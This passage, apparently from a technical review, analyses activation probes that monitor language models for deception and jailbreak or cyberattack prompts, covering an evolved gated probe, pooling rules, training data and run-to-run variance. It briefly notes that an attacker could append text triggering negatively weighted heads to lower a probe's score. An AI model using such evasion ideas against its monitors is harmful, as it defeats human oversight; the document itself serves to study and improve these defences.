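A probe may fail to transfer because it uses the wrong direction, even though the activations contain one that would work. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that hold the training data fixed. Yoo and Skapars' judge raised AUROC by 0.175 and 0.056 just by removing components, and both restricted probes in Bürger and colleagues' study beat logistic regression on role-playing lies.

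Ying and colleagues seem to provide even stronger support. They measured the similarity between a probe trained on one dataset and a probe trained on the test dataset, giving more weight to directions in which the test activations vary:

similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer performance, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, so a probe whose scores closely match those of a successful probe will succeed too. The calculation also requires a probe trained on the new data, so it can't identify a good direction in advance. The result does show that the low cosine similarities Azizian and colleagues found between tasks can be misleading, because they count directions in which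 the activations hardly vary.

The other explanation is that a probe can't learn to tell the right direction from the wrong ones when its training data is too narrow. Affirmative statements alone fit t_G + t_P at least as well as t_G, and telling the two apart requires negated statements. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on lies told to please a user, but a single probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together did well on each of them. They tested that probe on new examples of the kinds it had trained on, so the result shows that a shared direction exists, but it doesn't show that varied training would find one that works on an unfamiliar kind of lie.

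These explanations are compatible, because the training data determine which direction an unrestricted probe learns. When several directions fit the data equally well, choosing between them takes extra information. That information can come from labelled examples with negated statements and varied styles, or from the language model judge's general knowledge about deception. A direction's variance provides very little of it, so keeping only the highest-variance components rarely helps.

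More varied training data seems the safer remedy where a researcher can get it, since it doesn't depend on a theory or a judge being right about the new texts. But it may not work. In Moustafa and colleagues' comparison of training sets, the mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations didn't give the best result on any test, and it had the lowest average at the earlier of the two layers. To find out whether subspace selection adds anything to varied data, a researcher could apply Yoo and Skapars' judge to a probe trained on several kinds of deception, then test the probe on a kind left out of training. If the gain disappeared, that would suggest the judge had only been compensating for narrow training data.

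## What do gates, min pooling and an orthogonality penalty add?

Nobody has published a measurement of what any of these three components adds on its own. They appear together in a probe that an automated search designed for Gemini. That probe did about as well as the rolling-mean attention probe, which has none of them. Algebra shows what each component can and can't do, and a few published results help narrow down where the gains came from.

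### The search

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves a program by having a language model rewrite it repeatedly. It scores each new version and gives the model the best ones as examples for the next rewrite. Kramár and colleagues started AlphaEvolve from a simple attention probe and had it generate and test about 2,500 designs.

The main comparison includes two of these designs. The early variant, from the first part of the search, differs from a MultiMax probe only in multiplying each head's maximum by a learned weight before adding the results. The final probe also has gates, min pooling and two penalties.

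### The final probe, step by step

The probe turns the activations of a text into one score in five steps:

1. It normalises each token's activation by subtracting the mean of the entries and dividing by their standard deviation.
2. A small neural network converts the normalised activation of token t into a shorter vector h_t.
3. Each head calculates a projection p·h_t and a gate, and multiplies them to get the token's value v_t.
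4. Each head takes the largest value over all the tokens, and also the smallest value with its sign reversed.
5. The probe multiplies each of these results by a learned output weight and adds them up.

The formula for a token's value in one head is

v_t = (p·h_t) × softplus(g·h_t), where softplus(a) = ln(1 + e^a)

Softplus is close to zero when *a* is very negative and close to *a* when *a* is large, so the gate can shrink or amplify a token's projection. It can't change the projection's sign because softplus is always positive.

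Normalisation matters more with a maximum than with a mean. Without it, a token whose activation vector is ten times as long as the others would have a projection about ten times as large, and could determine the maximum because of its length alone.

The small network and the gate make the token values non-linear in the activation, so this is not a linear probe.

Training minimises

cross-entropy loss + λ₁ × (sum of the absolute values of all weights) + λ₂ × ‖WᵀW − I‖²

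Each row of the matrix W is one head's projection vector p. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The second term is the L1 penalty and the third is the orthogonality penalty. The published description doesn't give the values of λ₁ and λ₂ or the number of heads.

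### An example with two heads and three tokens

Suppose the small network outputs two numbers per token. Head 1 has projection vector (0.6, 0.8) and gate vector (−1, 1). Head 2 has projection vector (0.8, −0.6) and gate vector (1, 0).

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network output h | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (0, −1) |
| Head 1, projection | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Head 1, gate | 0.31 | 3.05 | 0.31 |
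| Head 1, value | 0.63 | 3.05 | −0.25 |
| Head 2, projection | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.6 |
| Head 2, gate | 2.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Head 2, value | 2.13 | −0.63 | 0.42 |

The maxima are 3.05 and 2.13, and the negated minima are 0.25 and 0.63. If the output weights are 0.5 and −0.5 for the maxima and 1 for both negated minima, the text score is

0.5 × 3.05 − 0.5 × 2.13 + 0.25 + 0.63 = 1.34

The sigmoid converts this to a probability of 0.79.

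A MultiMax probe with the same projections but no gates would select token 1 for both heads and score 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0. Here the gate moves head 1's maximum to token 2, and min pooling also includes token 3. In training, each head passes a gradient to at most two tokens per step, compared with one in MultiMax.

### Min pooling amounts to extra max heads

Reversing the sign of every value turns the smallest into the largest. Because the gate is positive and doesn't depend on p, the minus sign can move inside the projection:

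−min v_t = max (−v_t) = max [(−p)·h_t × softplus(g·h_t)]

The negated minimum therefore equals the maximum of a head with the opposite direction and the same gate. In the example, the opposite of head 2's direction is (−0.8, 0.6), which gives values of −2.13, 0.63 and −0.42. Their maximum is 0.63, as before.

Min pooling alone gives a high score only if every token scores high. The evolved probe instead uses the negated minimum, which is large if any single token has a strongly negative value, so it can detect a short attack in a long text, as a maximum can. It behaves like ordinary min pooling only if its output weight is negative.

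A probe with ten heads of this kind could be rewritten as a gated MultiMax probe with 20 heads in ten opposite pairs, plus output weights. The ten-head version needs half as many projection and gate weights and avoids a conflict with the orthogonality penalty, which would push two separate heads away from pointing in opposite directions. But the minimum adds no kind of evidence that additional max heads couldn't provide.

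### Learned output weights let tokens lower the score

In principle, output weights add something to MultiMax only when they are negative, which lets a head count against the property. A positive weight is redundant because multiplying a head's maximum by 3, for example, gives the same result as making its projection vector three times as long, which training could do anyway.

In MultiMax, every head's maximum counts towards the score. Appending text leaves the earlier activations unchanged, so neither the maximums nor the score can fall. This is part of why MultiMax raises false alarms on very long prompts. If some heads have negative output weights, their increases can offset those of other heads. For example, a negatively weighted head that responds to ordinary software documentation could lower the score of a harmless code repository.

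An attacker could exploit the same property by appending text that triggers the heads with negative weights. The published descriptions omit the number of negative output weights in the evolved probes, so neither effect is certain to occur in practice.

### The gate combines two signals

When the gate's input is large, a token's value is close to (p·h_t)(g·h_t), the product of two weighted sums. This product is highest when both sums are fairly high, whereas adding them could give a high value because of one alone.

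Suppose the projection responds to the names of hacking tools and the gate responds to requests for instructions. One token scores 4 on the tool signal and 0 on the request signal, and another scores 2 on both. Adding the signals gives 4 for each token. With the gate, the first token gets 4 × 0.69 = 2.8 and the second gets 2 × 2.13 = 4.3, so the token with both signals scores higher. This could reduce false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, which often mention the same tools as attacks.

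But the small network before the gate can already combine signals. For example, one of its units could stay at zero unless both signals reach it through earlier units and their sum exceeds some limit. The gate may make such combinations easier to learn, but only an experiment without the gate could show whether the probe needs it.

Unlike an attention weight, a softplus gate depends only on its own token, so it has the same value in a text of 100 tokens as in one of a million. This avoids dilution, but it puts no limit on how high a single stray token can score.

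A token muted by a gate near zero stays in the pool with a value of about 0. If a head's values on two other tokens are −3 and −2, the maximum is about 0, whereas removing the muted token would make it −2. So in a long text with at least one muted token, a head's maximum and negated minimum rarely fall much below zero.

### What the orthogonality penalty asks for

The formula compares WᵀW with the identity matrix, which is slightly odd. With k heads and a network output of d entries, WᵀW is a d × d matrix. If k < d, it cannot equal the identity, so the penalty cannot reach zero.

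The matrix that describes how the heads relate to each other is WWᵀ, which has k rows and k columns. Its diagonal contains the squared length of each head, and its other entries are the dot products between different heads. The two penalties turn out to be nearly the same. Writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and multiplying out the squares, gives

‖WᵀW − I‖² = tr(WᵀWWᵀW) − 2 tr(WᵀW) + d

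‖WWᵀ − I‖² = tr(WWᵀWWᵀ) − 2 tr(WWᵀ) + k

Moving the first matrix in a product to the end doesn't change the trace, so the first two terms are the same in both lines. Therefore

‖WᵀW − I‖² = ‖WWᵀ − I‖² + (d − k)

The constant d − k has no effect on training. What remains is

Σ_i (‖p_i‖² − 1)² + Σ_{i≠j} (p_i·p_j)²

The penalty is lowest when the heads are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are all at right angles to each other. For example, the heads (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) both have length 1, but their dot product is 0.6. The version with WWᵀ gives 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and the printed version gives 1.72. The difference is the number of dimensions minus the number of heads, 3 − 2 = 1. The two heads in the earlier example are orthonormal, so they have no penalty.

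The orthogonality penalty is presumably meant to stop several heads from learning the same thing, but it doesn't guarantee this. If two entries of the network's output always have the same value, a head that uses only the first entry and a head that uses only the second are orthogonal but have identical projections on every token. The network is trained along with the heads, so it could learn to produce such duplicates.

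The orthogonality penalty also covers only the heads' projection weights, which are a very small share of the probe's weights. If the evolved probe's network had two layers of 100 units, like the networks in the study's other probes, and the activations had 8,192 entries, the first layer alone would have about 819,000 weights. Ten heads would have 1,000 projection weights.

### How the two penalties interact

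Training can partly avoid an L1 penalty on the heads, when it is used alone, by rescaling the weights. For example, halving a head's projection vector and doubling its output weights leaves the score unchanged, but lowers the total penalty if the absolute projection weights add up to more than twice as much as the absolute output weights. The orthogonality penalty discourages this by pushing each head's projection vector back towards length 1.

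Among heads of length 1, the L1 penalty favours those that use a single entry. These vectors all have length 1:

| Head | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|
| One entry of 1, the rest 0 | 1 |
| Entries of 0.6 and 0.8, the rest 0 | 1.4 |
| 100 entries of 0.1 | 10 |

Together, the two penalties push each head to select one output of the small network, different for each head. If the penalties were strong enough to achieve this fully, the projection would only select among the network's outputs, possibly flipping their signs.

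A head that selects one network output may still depend on nearly every entry of the original activation, as with sparse autoencoder features. The L1 penalty also applies to the network's weights and could reduce the number of entries the head depends on, but nobody has reported how many weights end up near zero.

### Test results

Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and reported the run that did best on validation data. The third column shows the test error of a more typical run, the one in the middle of the validation ranking:

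| Probe | Weighted error | Weighted error, middle run | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final evolved probe | 2.53% | 2.9% | 11.28% |
| Rolling-mean attention | 2.64% | 2.7% | 2.41% |
| Early evolved variant | 2.87% | 3.7% | 42.28% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 3.8% | 2.40% |
| MultiMax | 5.35% | 7.6% | 5.17% |

The final probe and rolling-mean attention are statistically indistinguishable. When the researchers resampled the training runs and repeated the selection, rolling-mean attention had a lower test error than the final probe in 51% of resamples. The final probe beat plain attention in more than 96% of resamples and MultiMax in more than 99%.

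These percentages account for chance in training but not for the choice of test texts, which also matters here. The long harmless prompts strongly affect the weighted error. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 812 such prompts. If that is the size of the set, one extra false alarm raises the error by about 0.05 points, and the gap between 2.53% and 2.64% is equivalent to about two false alarms.

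The paper, including its appendices, reports no test that removes one component from the final probe and keeps the rest, so we don't know how much each component contributes. The closest substitute is to compare designs that differ in a few ways.

The early variant differs from MultiMax mainly in its output weights, and it flagged 1.1% of long harmless prompts instead of 7.8%. That reduction alone would lower the weighted error by 2.9 points, more than the whole gap between the two probes. The early variant also missed more jailbreaks (42%), which partly offset this gain. The jailbreaks in this test are fixed transformations of harmful prompts, such as appending a string of characters. If added text can lower the score, one would expect both fewer false alarms on long harmless text and more missed jailbreaks. This explanation is untested, and the search could have changed other details of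 the early variant, such as its learning rate.

The comparison also depends on which training run is chosen. Kramár and colleagues report that the lowest test error among the 100 MultiMax runs was 2.9%, compared with 2.0% for the early variant's best run. This 0.9-point gap is much smaller than the 2.5-point gap between the runs chosen on validation data, so some of MultiMax's disadvantage comes from how runs were selected.

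The final probe adds the gates, the minima and the penalties to the early variant. Its weighted error was 0.34 points lower. Better detection of jailbreaks alone reduced the error by 0.54 points, but the final probe was slightly worse on the other eight test sets taken together. The early variant flagged only 1.7% of long harmless prompts, so the gates don't seem necessary to keep false alarms low on long text. The median runs favour the final probe more clearly, with an error of 2.9% against 3.7%, so the additions may make good results more consistent. On the academic datasets, the two variants performed almost equally.

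The final probe's lead over plain attention also depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. Cutting that weight from 5 to 1 leads to stricter thresholds. Both evolved probes then had a weighted error of 0.96%, compared with 0.94% for attention and 0.88% for rolling-mean attention. At those thresholds, the final probe missed 30% of long attacks and 47% of jailbreaks. The early variant missed 8% of long attacks and 52% of jailbreaks, and rolling-mean attention missed 10% and 8%. An operator who needs very few false alarms therefore has no reason to prefer the final probe to the much simpler rolling-mean design.

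### Were the penalties necessary?

The other probes in the study had almost no restriction on their weights. Their optimiser, AdamW, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which has a similar effect to an L2 penalty. With the published settings, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.003, the usual version of AdamW multiplies each weight by 0.9999997 per step. Over 1,000 steps, this shrinks each weight by 0.03%.

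Rolling-mean attention matched the final probe under these conditions, so L1 and orthogonality penalties aren't necessary to reach an error of about 2.6%. Kramár and colleagues saw little or no overfitting on validation data, even though the optimiser used every training example 1,000 times, so the penalties may have had little to correct. They could still have helped on kinds of text missing from the validation data, such as jailbreaks, where the final probe improved most over the early variant.

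### How far can the search be trusted?

The search rewarded designs on a different scale from the one used in the final comparison. Its error measure took the largest of several weighted error rates. The weights were 200 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 40 for false alarms on long prompts, 6.7 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity prompts, and 4 for missed attacks, whether short or long. On this scale the following rates are all equally bad:

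| Type of error | Rate that gives a weighted error of 2 |
|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary prompts | 1% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 5% |
| False alarms on cybersecurity prompts | 30% |
| Missed attacks | 50% |

Only the worst term counts, so catching more attacks did not help a design while its false alarms were the larger term. This may be why the final probe flagged only 0.1% of short ordinary prompts, the lowest rate of any probe or language model in the main comparison.

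Chance also affected the search, because some random starting weights happen to suit the error measure and make a design look better than it is. Kramár and colleagues believe that this effect caused a large early drop in error, and the evolved designs improved less on the test data than on the search's own scores. The researchers reduced the problem by training each design several times.

If 2,500 designs were equally good and their measured errors differed only by independent noise, the best-scoring one would still appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. Averaging each design over four runs would halve the noise and the apparent gain. Designs in a real search build on each other, so their results aren't independent, but the bias is in the same direction.

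The search also used results on long prompts to help decide which designs to keep, although no probe's weights were trained on them. The evolved probes' success on long prompts is therefore less surprising than it would be for a design chosen without that information. The paper describes this feedback inconsistently. The main text includes long attacks but excludes long harmless prompts, while an appendix includes both and gives false alarms on the harmless ones a weight of 40.

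Kramár and colleagues think this didn't contaminate the results much, because the final design also did well on another model with academic datasets. That is reasonable evidence that the design is of some use elsewhere. But those datasets don't include million-token prompts, so they can't show whether the search adapted the design to long prompts in particular. The problem also affects the researchers' own designs, since they developed MultiMax specifically for long inputs.

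A component's presence in the winning program is weak evidence that it helps. The language model can make several changes in one rewrite, and a useless change survives if it is made alongside a useful one. One of the search's instructions was to propose ideas so crazy that nobody else would think of them, and late programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". A search that encourages strange additions and doesn't penalise complexity will tend to accumulate parts that do nothing.

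The missing experiment is fairly simple. A researcher could retrain separate versions of the final probe without the gates, without the minima, without each penalty, and with only positive output weights, using 100 starting points for each. Testing on new long prompts would also remove the concern about feedback.

### Gates over tokens and layers

Another January 2026 study, Meyoyan and Del Corro's *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, seems at first to provide direct evidence for gates. Its probes use the activations from every layer of a model. Each probe combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, combines the layers' vectors into a single vector, and then applies a linear classifier.

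They compared three ways of combining vectors, using the same one for both tokens and layers:

- Direct pooling takes the mean or the max of each dimension.
- The scoring gate gives each vector x_i a score s_i = tanh(w·x_i) and averages the vectors with softmax weights based on these scores.
- Multi-head self-attention first lets every vector draw information from all the others, and then takes the mean or the max.

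The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and two collections of prompts. ToxicChat contains about 10,000 prompts from real users, some of them toxic or intended as jailbreaks. WildGuardMix has about 89,000 examples from several sources, including artificial ones. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) with the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)

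A perfect classifier scores 100%.

| Method | Trained weights | Trained and tested on ToxicChat | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 3,000 | 73.5% | 53.3% |
| Scoring gate | 100,000 | 80.5% | 64.8% |
| Multi-head self-attention | 35 million | 84.5% | 72.9% |

The learned methods did better, and their lead grew when the training and test texts came from different collections. The gate's lead over direct pooling rose from 7 points to 11.5. F1 depends on the threshold, but the methods ranked in the same order on a measure that covers all thresholds. These results fit the earlier pattern in which learned weights transfer well when a probe has many varied training examples. Meyoyan and Del Corro don't report how much the transfer results vary between training runs.

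The scoring gate is a form of attention pooling, unlike the gate that AlphaEvolve found. Its weights add up to 1, so extra tokens reduce the weight of the others. The tanh function also keeps every score between −1 and 1, so one vector can have at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. A softplus gate's weights don't have to add up to 1, and its scores have no upper limit. If five tokens in a text of 100 carry the evidence, the scoring gate can give them at most 28% of the weight, compared with 5% under equal weighting. In a text of 10,000 tokens, their share can't exceed 0.4%.

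The benefit may also come more from how the method handles layers than from how it handles tokens. Llama-3.2-3B provides 29 vectors per token, including the word embedding that enters the first layer. Direct pooling treats them all alike, although some layers are much more useful than others for detecting toxicity. The gate can put up to 84% of the weight on the last 12 layers, compared with 41% under equal weighting, and it favoured roughly those layers on toxic prompts. A mean-pooled probe on one well-chosen layer might have closed much of the gap, but the study doesn't include one.

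The gate's advantage also varied between models and tasks. On ToxicChat, it was 7.7 points with Qwen3-30B-A3B but 1.9 with GPT-OSS-20B. Its advantage in accuracy was 15 points for identifying the emotion in a text and 1 point on film reviews.

Tuning may account for some of these differences. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 settings per dataset and found that direct pooling and the scoring gate were very sensitive to the learning rate. On ToxicChat, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 across settings for these two methods and from about 0.75 to 0.90 for self-attention.

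Self-attention can change a token's vector based on the tokens around it before pooling, rather than only changing the token's weight in an average, so the probe can respond to relations between words. Size doesn't seem to explain its lead, since versions with 18 million to 283 million parameters all scored between 82.8% and 84.5%. On prompts of up to 512 tokens, self-attention raised the time per prompt from 26 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 31 for the scoring gate and 30 for direct pooling. The difference would be larger on longer prompts because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length.

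Four probes would be enough to separate the effect of gating over tokens from that of gating over layers. One would use direct pooling for both, one would use the gate for both, one would use the gate only for tokens, and one only for layers. If the probe with the gate only for layers did as well as the one with the gate for both, learned token weights would contribute little to the result.

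## How much of the difference between probes comes from data, fitting and chance?

Changing the training data or the fitting method can affect a probe's score more than switching between two good pooling rules, and some published gaps are small enough to be due to chance. But the studies that measure these effects often test a wide range of data or fitting methods and only a narrow range of pooling rules, so they may understate how much pooling matters.

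### Training prompts

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes to find out which choices matter most. They followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design, in which both classes use the same factual statements and differ only in the instruction to be honest or deceptive. They varied the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer, and the response tokens whose activations they averaged. Some instruction pairs were general, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Always tell lies", while others targeted one kind of deception, such as white lies, evasion or invented evidence.

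An analysis of variance divides the spread in a set of scores among the choices that produced it. These are the shares for AUROC:

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens included | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The last share, 0.6%, is for the choice of which tokens to pool, which the paper sometimes calls "token aggregation". The five options were the first five tokens, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and only the chat template tokens. The paper describes taking the mean of the selected tokens, and no option uses a maximum or learned weights. The 0.6% therefore doesn't show how much replacing the mean with attention or MultiMax would matter.

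A factor's share of the variance also depends on how much the tested options differ. Suppose two instruction pairs give AUROCs 0.30 apart, and two pooling rules give AUROCs 0.04 apart. The instructions then account for 98% of the variance. If the researcher replaces one of the pooling rules and the AUROC gap between the two rules becomes 0.20, the instructions' share falls to 69%, although their effect hasn't changed. Seven of the 57 instruction pairs in the study were controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. If the 2,000 probes include some trained on these controls, the controls widen the range for instructions further.

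Even so, the instructions matter. A probe with the original instructions averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The best single instruction pair, chosen on validation data, averaged 0.721, and choosing the best deception-specific pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The last figure is too optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose each pair by its test score. When they chose the best pair on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with the 6% expected by chance, so a good part of the ranking is not random.

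Probes trained on part of each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. They may have relied on accidental differences between the honest and deceptive examples, but their scores show how much a linear probe can gain from training data that matches the test data. Kumar's gains from adding answer styles fit this pattern. Comparing two deception studies with different instructions therefore can't show which pooling rule is better, even if both studies use the same model and test set.

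### Training with a handful of positives

The number of examples in each class can change the ranking too. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested 13 probes for cases where examples of misbehaviour are scarce. Three kinds of probe each came in four versions, with mean, max, last-token and softmax pooling:

- a linear probe on the activations
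- a linear probe on 1,024 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features
- a cosine probe, which measures whether a text's activation points more towards the average positive or the average negative

The thirteenth was a single-head attention probe. The tasks were to detect spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B. Each training set had between one and about 150 positives, and either an equal number of negatives or a fixed large number (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

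Here is how the larger number of negatives changed the results, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC:

| Test texts | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
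| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were very scarce. They brought no clear benefit on the text messages, the only kind of text in the table that differs from the emails the probes were trained on.

The attention probe's ranking depended on both the class balance and the measure. On spam emails, it had a lower AUROC when negatives far outnumbered positives, but often a high true positive rate when the classes were equal. The lower AUROC may be due to class weighting rather than attention pooling. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the rarer class more weight in the loss for the linear and SAE probes, but list no such weighting for the attention probe. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, an unweighted loss depends almost entirely on the negatives. Bakker and Louizos' attention probe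 improved substantially when they reweighted the classes, so a comparison that weights only some of the probes is unfair to the others.

Artificial examples also affected the probes differently. When GPT-4o-mini wrote enough extra spam to double the number of positives, the average AUROC of the five best probes rose by 0.026, about as much as from doubling the number of real examples. With 10 or 20 times as many positives, SAE probes kept improving, the gains for linear probes tapered off, and cosine probes got much worse. A cosine probe depends directly on the average positive, so many similar artificial emails can pull that average away from real spam. A researcher comparing SAE and cosine probes could therefore make the gap much larger by generating more data. The size of the training set alone can also change how probes compare, as in McKenzie and colleagues' study, where the mean did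 well on small sets.

### Two linear probes with different scores

Sometimes the baseline is the problem. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on academic datasets and found that their own linear probe did far worse than the logistic regression that Kantamneni and colleagues had fitted on the same datasets and model. These are the AUROCs, with the team's ten-head attention probe for comparison:

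| Dataset | Team's linear probe | Logistic regression | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Justice | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Entertainment news | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Political news | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Technology news | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
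| Short descriptions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The attention probe beats the team's linear probe by 0.17 but logistic regression by only 0.03, so about four-fifths of the more complex design's apparent benefit disappears with a better linear baseline. In the paper's text, the median for logistic regression is 0.944 instead of 0.951, probably because that figure covers 12 datasets rather than these nine.

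Kramár and colleagues blame their training settings, which they had tuned for much larger probes, and the published values make this plausible. Their optimiser, AdamW, usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, however large the gradient is. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, a weight can move by only about 0.1. If a feature's average differs by 0.1 between the classes, that feature can add only about 0.01 to the difference between their average scores. Probes with several layers can compensate by combining many small changes.

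But the two linear probes also seem to differ in pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token's activation, whereas Kramár and colleagues define their linear probe as an average over tokens. This difference could also explain the results. The two probes score about the same on news topics, where relevant words appear throughout the text. Logistic regression scores much higher on most of the ethics datasets, where the answer depends on how the parts of the text fit together, and the model may not have combined those parts until the last token. Fitting ordinary logistic regression to the averaged activations would show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

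The attention probe also has an advantage unrelated to attention, a small network that first transforms each activation. On Gemma-2-9B, this network gives the probe about 370,000 weights, compared with 3,584 for a linear probe. Kramár and colleagues define a probe that combines such a network with mean pooling, but they don't include it in their main results table. Without its results, it's unclear how much of the gap between the linear and attention probes comes from the network and how much from the pooling rule.

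### Optimisers and fitting methods

EleutherAI ran a cleaner test of the optimiser by fitting mean-pooled probes with both AdamW and LBFGS. AdamW adjusts the weights using running averages of recent gradients. LBFGS also uses past gradients, but to estimate how the loss curves, so it can take larger steps in directions where the loss changes slowly. The probes were more accurate with LBFGS.

The choice of optimiser changed how the mean probe compared with the attention probe. The eight-head attention probe beat the mean probe trained with AdamW on every MOSAIC dataset, but beat the one trained with LBFGS on only most of them. The loss of a mean-pooled linear probe is convex, so researchers can check whether the optimiser has come close to the lowest possible loss, which they can't do for an attention probe. EleutherAI trained the attention probe only with AdamW, for 500 steps, so better settings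 might improve it too.

PoolBench compared four ways of finding a direction, averaged over all its concepts, pooling rules and models:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.737 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 |
| First principal component of the differences between the classes | 0.706 |
| RepE, an earlier method based on contrasting pairs | 0.591 |

Whether the fitting method or pooling seems to matter more depends on which options the researcher compares. Agarwal concludes that the fitting method matters more, because the best and worst methods differ by 0.15, while hierarchical averaging beats the last token by only 0.016. But the first gap covers the full range of fitting methods, and the second is between two reasonable pooling rules. The best and worst pooling rules differ by 0.28, and the two best fitting methods by only 0.006. Choosing between logistic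 regression and the difference of means, or between the last token and an average, has little effect on PoolBench's overall score.

It is also unclear which fitting method produced PoolBench's ranking of pooling rules. Agarwal says the scores come from logistic regression, but also says that the direction is always the difference of means. For each of the three models, the average score in the ranking is within 0.0001 of the difference-of-means result and does not match the logistic regression result. The ranking may therefore apply to difference-of-means probes, which are much more restricted than logistic regression probes.

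### Random starting weights

Two probes with the same design and training data can still differ, because training begins from random weights. Across ten of Kramár and colleagues' designs, keeping the best of 100 runs on validation data lowered the weighted test error by 0.008 on average compared with the run in the middle of the validation ranking, but the median reduction was only 0.003. Two designs tested with MultiMax account for most of the average:

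| Design | Middle run | Selected run | Run with lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-mean attention | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Rolling-mean attention, 20 heads, tested with MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Linear, mean | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

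The last column is only a diagnostic, because nobody can choose a run by its test error before using the probe. It shows that the validation data often failed to identify the best run. The attention probe's error of 0.018 is too low for a run that misses 88% of long attacks, unless that run misses only about 4% of the other kinds. So at least one random start probably produced an attention probe that worked on long prompts, even though it trained only on short ones. The validation data had no long prompts, so nobody could use them to identify that run.

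The two linear probes differ only in the rule used for testing. With the mean, the middle run's error is close to the best run's, but with the highest moving average, the errors are much further apart. Different runs therefore gave similar average scores but different peaks, perhaps because training stopped early or because the loss hardly depends on some of the weights. A probe tested with a maximum needs more training runs than one tested with a mean.

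Kramár and colleagues conclude that the choice of design matters over 13 times as much as choosing among runs. They compare the median gain from choosing among runs, 0.003, with the gap between the linear mean probe and the best design, whose middle run they give an error of 0.025. The lowest such error in their detailed table is 0.027, which makes the ratio about 12. Part of this gap may be due to the poorly fitted linear baseline. The gap between the middle runs of attention and rolling-mean attention is 0.011, only about four times the median gain from choosing among runs.

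### How many long attacks were in the test?

A small test set can make equally good probes look different, even without any variation in training. Every published error rate on long attacks is a multiple of 1/231, except for the probe trained on long prompts. For example, 3.03% is 7/231, 4.76% is 11/231 and 87.88% is 203/231.

One of the paper's dataset tables lists 1,718 long attacks for testing. According to another section, 1,711 of all 2,147 long attacks resembled the training data and had to be removed, which left 436. Neither 1,718 nor 436 fits the rates as well as 231, since 13 misses out of 436 would be 2.98% and 14 would be 3.21%. In the same check on the multi-turn tests, the rates fit 259 attacks and 61 harmless conversations, which add up to the 320 listed in the dataset table. For short attacks, the rates fit 431 prompts rather than the 918 listed. The researchers may have filtered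 some sets after making the table.

On 231 long attack prompts, rolling-mean attention missed 7 (3.03%) and the final probe from the automated search missed 11 (4.76%). The 95% confidence intervals, about 1.5% to 6.1% and 2.7% to 8.3%, overlap widely.

Both probes scored the same prompts, so a paired test is more sensitive. It uses only the prompts that one probe caught and the other missed. The evidence for rolling-mean attention is strongest if its seven misses are all among the other probe's 11, which leaves four prompts that only rolling-mean attention caught. If the two probes were equally good, all four would favour the same probe with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The gap therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level, whichever prompts the probes missed.

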